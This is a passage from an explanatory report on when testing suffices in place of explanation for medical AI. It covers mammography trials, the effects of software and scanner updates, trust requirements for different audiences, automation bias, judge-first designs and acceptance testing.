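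The increase in cancers found at screening is much better established but harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Most of the remaining 65 would presumably have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused any trouble. AI led to earlier treatment in the first case and unnecessary treatment in the second. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers plan to study the next round of screening, which should help to distinguish the two.

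### What the results justify believing

A health service can believe that using Transpara this way, in a setting like Sweden's, finds more cancers, reduces radiologists' reading work by 44%, and is very unlikely to raise interval cancers by as much as a fifth. It doesn't need to know how Transpara scores an image to believe this, so testing has replaced explanation for the decision to adopt it. The trial did not test whether radiologists need explanations, because everyone who used the program saw its marks.

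The MASAI result applies to the whole screening arrangement, including the radiologists, who were moderately to highly experienced. The trial used one type of mammography machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists or assisted a single radiologist. All three had encouraging results, but the review advises against averaging them because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

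Some proposals go further than MASAI did. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian estimate that radiologists could skip about 70% of readings and miss only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That estimate comes from applying a program to past examinations. MASAI cannot support it, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. A 2025 review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against opaque programs compelling when they act alone, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations.

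A radiologist can conclude less from the MASAI trial than the health service can. The trial shows that working with the program is safe on average, but not whether the mark on a particular mammogram is a tumour or a harmless cyst. It also doesn't show why radiologists using the program found more cancers. The marks might have helped, or the radiologists might have paid closer attention to mammograms they knew to be high-risk. According to Allegretto, the researchers are now running the program on the control group's mammograms to find out. Until then, MASAI gives a radiologist no reason to search unmarked areas less carefully.

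The trial gives patients two useful numbers. About 1 in 650 women screened with AI had an interval cancer, compared with about 1 in 570 screened without it. A clear result is therefore good news but not a guarantee, and a woman who later finds a lump should see a doctor whatever score the program gave. Of the women whom radiologists called back after AI-supported screening, roughly 3 in 10 had cancer. A patient can use these numbers without understanding the program, but if she has implants or is much younger than the women in the trial, she should ask whether they apply to her.

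### After an update or a new scanner

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. A later version, 2.1, became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the final results came out. A service that adopts AI because of MASAI may therefore be buying a version that the trial never tested.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations with known outcomes. The new version was better overall. It gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But the change did not help everyone:

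| | Gained the highest score | Lost it | Total with the highest score, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 58 | 11 | 642 and 689 |
| 200 interval cancers | 23 | 24 | 90 and 89 |

The update changed the result for 47 women with interval cancers, but the totals don't show this. Under a rule like MASAI's, a cancer that lost the highest score might get one reader instead of two. Three of the 11 cancers that lost it at screening had looked at least moderately suspicious to both of the original radiologists, so a single reader would probably have caught those three.

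Such a comparison is quick and cheap, and a service could require one before every update. If the new version does at least as well on old mammograms, it is reasonable to expect results like MASAI's, but they are not proven, because the comparison doesn't test how radiologists will respond to the new version's marks.

A new scanner can cause more trouble than a new version of the program. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the Google program would have recalled 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic machine. The researchers then ran the program at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. At the two services that ran those sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had chosen the cut-off for flagging using mammograms from about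 2016, and had to change it after roughly two weeks.

In Scotland, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom another commercial program would have recalled, although that program had not changed. The human readers' recall rate hardly moved. Researchers traced the problem by using information stored with each image to compare the dates of the upgrades with the dates of the jumps. A good record of equipment changes helped them find the cause when a heat map would not have.

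These faults were easy to notice because they produced many false alarms. A fault that made the program miss cancers would be more dangerous. If a new scanner made tumours harder for the program to detect, the recall rate would fall, which might seem like an improvement until the missed cancers appeared over the next two or three years. A service cannot rule this out by testing the program on its old mammograms, since none came from the new scanner. It could borrow mammograms from a service that already uses the machine, or keep two human readers for a while and compare their findings with the program's scores, which would be hidden from the readers.

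### Four questions to ask

Anyone deciding whether test results are enough can ask four questions about the person and the decision.

1. **Did the test cover the same kind of people, equipment and version, and the same decision?** If not, someone needs to run a new test before relying on the old one.
2. **Do mistakes come to light?** If they do, people can correct a misleading test result. If they don't, the test is nearly the only evidence, and someone has to repeat it regularly.
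3. **Can anyone undo the harm?** If not, the test has to rule out smaller risks, and a second safeguard such as another reader is worth paying for.
4. **Could the person do something useful with an explanation?** If so, they should have one as well, provided that someone has checked that it improves their decisions.

Testing is enough when the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. Irreversible harm does not change that by itself. A missed cancer may be fatal, but stricter testing of the system might prevent the miss, while an explanation that nobody can use will not.

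| Person and decision | Same as the test? | Do mistakes come to light? | Reversible? | Could they use an explanation? | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service adopting AI-supported screening | Only with similar women, scanners and software | Yes, if it counts interval cancers | It can drop the program but not undo missed cancers | Hardly | Test results |
| Radiologist judging one mark | On average only | Often after years | A false alarm usually, a missed cancer no | Yes, by looking at the marked area | Test results and an explanation |
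| Woman with a clear mammogram | If she resembles the women tested | Often only when symptoms appear | Not always | No | Test results, and advice on symptoms |
| Refused loan applicant | No test covers errors in her file | Only if she sees the file | Usually | Yes, by correcting the file | An explanation |
| Person asking a chatbot about a headache | Rarely | Perhaps too late | Not always | Only a list of warning signs to check | A tested chatbot, and the list |

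Few developers have tested a chatbot with ordinary people describing their own symptoms, and an explanation of the chatbot's reasoning would not make up for that. Without such a test, a person with a sudden, severe headache has no good reason to let the chatbot decide whether they should go to hospital.

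## Writing the trust requirements for a system with several audiences

A hospital planning to buy a chest X-ray program like the Singapore clinic's can turn its list of audiences and decisions into written requirements. Each must be specific enough for someone to check whether the program meets it. "The program must be explainable" is too vague, because any heat map would satisfy it.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a better template, which specifies who a system must be explainable to, in what context and about what. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) adds the form of the explanation, its level of detail and the criteria for accepting it. The criteria seem hard to write. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on work at Daimler Truck, participants who wrote explainability requirements in ordinary language were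 unsure how to make them measurable.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that makes transparency checkable. The standard defines up to five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" An assessor only has to check whether the feature is present. This works well for records, which an investigator either has or lacks. Requirements for trust also have to measure what people do, because the robot's answers might persuade them to rely on it when it is wrong.

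### Requirements for the chest X-ray program

All the thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Audience | Decision | What they must trust | Grounds supplied | Measure and threshold | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whether to release a version | That the program detects disease and not drains or scanner marks | Faithful heat maps; error rates by finding, scanner and patient group | It finds collapsed lungs without a drain at most 5 points less often than those with one | A good overall score, but a poor one at a new hospital |
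| Radiologist | Whether to accept the result for this film | That the result is right, or wrong in a way they can notice | Error rates for each finding; a heat map | With the heat map, they accept right results at least 4 points more often, and wrong ones at most 7 points more often | They hardly ever overrule the program, even when it is wrong |
| Patient | Whether to accept a clear result or come back | That a doctor answers for the result and will call if it changes | A short note on who has read the film, how often clear results are wrong and which symptoms matter | 90 of 100 patients can say who has read the film and when to come back | Patients stay at home with worsening symptoms |
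| Hospital buyer | Whether to buy the program and keep it | That doctors using it here will miss fewer illnesses | A trial of doctors with the program; a test on local films; stated limits | At most 20 in 10,000 patients go home with an illness that needed same-day care | Radiologists call more patients back the next day |
| Auditor | Whether the program treats groups fairly, or who was at fault | That the records are complete and match what doctors saw | Stored films, results, heat maps, cut-offs and version numbers | Rerunning 500 stored films gives the recorded result for at least 499 | Missing records, or results that nobody can reproduce |

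The buyer needs a trial of doctors using the system because, as *MDEF-AI* points out, two systems with the same technical performance can lead to different clinical outcomes depending on how clinicians use them. A statement of limits also matters to buyers. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 38% of builders wanted one when choosing a model for a product, compared with 15% when asking a factual question.

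The hospital should write down why the patient gets no heat map, so that someone can reconsider the decision if the reason stops being true. Winfield and colleagues record a reason like this in their example of a hospital vacuum cleaner, which needs no function for explaining itself because it has only a few behaviours.

Asking people what they want is a poor way to fill in the table. Obaidi and colleagues warn that people tend to say yes when asked if they want an explanation, because its drawbacks don't come to mind. They also point out that changing the system can remove the need for an explanation. If doctors keep asking why the program marks pacemakers, the developer could stop it from marking them.

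### Where the 7-point limit comes from

The radiologist's threshold depends on three assumptions: the program is right on 90% of films, the heat map makes radiologists accept correct results 4 percentage points more often, as a pilot suggests, and following a wrong result does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

The program is right on 900 of 1,000 films, and the heat map stops radiologists from rejecting 36 of those right results (4%). Following one more wrong result cancels the benefit of preventing five such rejections. The heat map therefore does more good than harm only if radiologists follow fewer than 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2 additional wrong results. Since the program gives 100 wrong results, that is an increase of 7.2 percentage points in the share they follow, which the table rounds down to 7.

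If following a wrong result did ten times as much harm, the limit would be 3.6 points. The hospital therefore has to agree on the ratio of harms before it tests the heat map, or people will be tempted to choose one that lets the heat map pass.

### Gaming, secrets and patient data

An explanation that helps an honest loan applicant can also help a dishonest one. Tomsett and colleagues mention that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand well. For example, if the lender tells a refused applicant that she would have needed €6,000 less income had she lived in a better neighbourhood, she might apply again using the address of a cousin who lives in one.

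The lender could leave the neighbourhood out of its explanations, but then applicants could not challenge its use. It could give the full formula only to a regulator, though applicants would have to rely on the regulator to spot unfair rules. Or it could explain the rule and check addresses against official records, which takes staff time and delays honest applicants. Checking is usually best because it stops false addresses from working and lets the lender disclose the rule. It does not help with facts that people can change without becoming better borrowers, such as how many bank accounts they have, so a lender probably should not score those at all.

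Auditors create a different conflict, since they need information that companies and patients have good reasons to keep private. Tomsett and colleagues suggest setting access by role. For example, a hospital could let its radiologists, but not its patients, see similar past films from other patients. People without access then have to take someone else's word for what the restricted material contains.

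Removing personal data from the records protects patients but may also remove evidence that investigators need. The vacuum cleaner's log contains no personal data and could still show why the robot hit a trolley, but a log without the X-ray would be of little use to someone investigating a missed tumour.

A trusted intermediary, such as an expert appointed by a court, can examine everything and publish only the conclusions. This takes time and money, and it works only if the intermediary is independent and competent.

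### Layered and adaptive explanations

The details engineers need can overwhelm other people and sometimes the engineers themselves. An AI expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) described getting "30 plots" at once and feeling "overwhelmed and angry at the AI". Paterakis and colleagues cite an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations made participants slower and less satisfied.

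A common proposal is to layer the explanation. A doctor might first see "Possible collapsed lung on the left; the program misses about 1 in 10 of these", then open the heat map, and then the error rates for each scanner. The drawback is that someone has to decide what goes in the first layer. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that explanations in plain text are prone to simplification, selective emphasis and invented content. Many people will also never open the lower layers, just as most people in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. Anything that could change the decision therefore belongs in the first layer.

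There is little evidence yet that layering improves decisions. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a layered design but leaves its evaluation to future work. An experiment cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that layering helps. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing them the whole solution worked better.

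Adaptive explanations, which change with the case or the person, have slightly better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases, each with advice from ChatGPT, and inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

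The trial can't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure helped. The light could also be green for a wrong answer if all the models make the same mistake.

An explanation could also adapt to the reader's expertise. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites a study in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. A simpler option is to let people choose their explanations, as several of the dairy farmers surveyed by Girmay and Möhrle wanted. But having that choice could make people rely on the system too much. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) cites research in which people who believed they had customised a system followed its recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were accurate. Varying explanations also make auditing harder, because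 the hospital has to store what each doctor saw.

### When one audience relies on another

Patients usually trust an X-ray result because they trust the radiologist. The radiologist relies on engineers to have tested the AI program, and its buyer may rely on an auditor. Winfield and colleagues expect lawyers and expert witnesses to depend on accident investigators in the same way. These chains are useful because few people can check everything themselves, but the person at the end of a chain may not know how much was checked.

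*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes an AI system that drafts a report in about three seconds. A radiologist pastes the draft into the reporting software and edits it. Junior physicians prepare the reports, senior physicians check and sign them, and patients can read them in the hospital's app.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI drafts contain a serious mistake. If the junior physician corrects 80% of these and the senior physician corrects 90% of the rest, only 2 reach patients. If each corrects only 20% because they assume someone else has looked carefully, 64 reach patients, who see the same signature as in the first case.

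The hospital therefore needs to measure each link separately. It could have senior physicians read a random sample of films without seeing the draft or the junior's report, then compare the results. This takes up some of the time the program was supposed to save. Without these measurements, telling patients that two doctors have checked the report might make them trust it more than they should.

### Requiring a first judgment

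A hospital can also make doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, the general term for measures that interrupt people before they accept an answer. Other examples are making people wait for the advice or click to see it.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested all three measures online with 199 people. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and chose a replacement. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people with a forcing measure followed it 48% of the time, while people who saw the advice and explanation at once followed it 64% of the time. But overall accuracy was about the same with or without a forcing measure, and people found the task more complex with one. The measures helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped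 people who don't. No measure clearly beat the others, so the experiment doesn't show that making a first judgment works better than a 30-second wait.

Professionals may stick to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing them. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that disagreed with the AI.

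On the findings where radiologists usually agree, the two groups compared as follows:

| | Saw AI results at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small, and the experiment had few participants. Judging first took no extra time, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups, but the radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful, which is reasonable given how little they used it.

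Physicians were more willing to revise their answers in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. They scored 82% when they judged first and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

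Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

In the trial, the model was instructed to analyse each case independently, but it seems to have used the doctor's answer anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from AI has to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its analysis.

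How a system handles disagreement between a person and the AI may matter more than which of them judges first. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose ten cases each, always judging before they saw the AI's answer. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Telling physicians that they shared responsibility equally with the AI made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu warn that the reminders could lose their effect as people tire of them.

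Forcing measures can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such measures did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Busy doctors may also stop using advice that takes too much effort to weigh. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments ignored the advice entirely because weighing it was too burdensome.

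On this evidence, a hospital should not require a first judgment for every film, but it could require one for a random tenth, which would also show how the radiologists perform alone. If judging first adds 10 seconds per film, it would add about 17 minutes a day for 100 films and less than 2 minutes for 10.

### The acceptance test

Before relying on the program, the hospital should test each row of the table with people from that audience. It should test the radiologist's row with radiologists working at their usual pace. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure increased people's reliance on the AI, so a test at a slower pace could make the design look safer than it is.

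The radiologists should read some films without the program, some with its result, and some with both the result and the heat map. Each film should be read under different conditions by different radiologists, so that easy films don't all end up in one condition. The hospital has to set the thresholds before anyone sees the data.

The number of wrong results needed depends on the limit. Let *p* be the share of wrong results that radiologists follow without the heat map, and *d* the largest increase the hospital will accept. The number of judgments of wrong results needed in each condition is roughly:

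n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the hospital 95% confidence intervals and an 80% chance of approving a heat map that does not increase over-reliance at all. If *p* is 20% and *d* is 7 points, *n* is about 510. Twenty-six radiologists would be enough if each judged 20 wrong results with the heat map and 20 without. Halving the limit would require four times as many judgments. The formula treats all judgments as independent, but judgments by the same radiologist tend to be alike, so a statistician should adjust *n*.

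A program that is right 90% of the time gets only 20 of 200 films wrong, so the hospital should select more films from its archive that the program gets wrong. It should mix these with plenty that the program gets right, which it also needs to check the expected 4-point gain. A hospital too small for such a test could share one with others or leave the heat map switched off.

Other audiences need different tests. Patients can read the note and say what they would do if their breathing got worse that night. The developer can plant a fault in some copies of the program and see whether engineers and auditors find it. The remaining copies should have no planted fault, to show how often people report one that isn't there.

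The hospital should repeat the relevant tests after a change to the program, heat map, cut-off or scanner. It can first run old films through the new version, then test with radiologists again if the results or heat maps differ much. The contract should require notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version until it finishes testing, even though this delays improvements.

### Common mistakes and how they show in the data

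| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Judging the design by how much people like it | Ratings rise, but people follow wrong results as often as before |
| Testing with too few wrong results | Agreement rises, but the over-reliance rate is missing or has a very wide margin of error |
| Leaving out the condition without explanations | The explanation seems to help, but the gain disappears when people see only the result |
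| Using students or developers in place of the real audience | Professionals overrule the program much more or less often than the testers did |
| Requiring a first judgment that nobody reconsiders | First and final answers are almost identical, even when the AI was right |
| Showing the doctor's answer to the AI | The AI agrees with the doctor much more often than when it works alone |
| Keeping old thresholds after an update | The share of flagged films jumps or falls on the date of the change |
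| Reporting one average for everyone | Gains in one group hide losses in another |

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives an example of the last mistake. Overall, readers correctly cleared 79% of healthy patients both with and without AI. Among inexperienced readers, however, that share fell from 81% to 66% with AI, while the share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but a hospital with many inexperienced readers would want to investigate it and could not see it in the overall figure.

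Some of these signs also have harmless causes. Radiologists may overrule a program less often because it has improved, or because they have stopped checking. To find out which, the hospital has to check whether radiologists still catch the program's mistakes.
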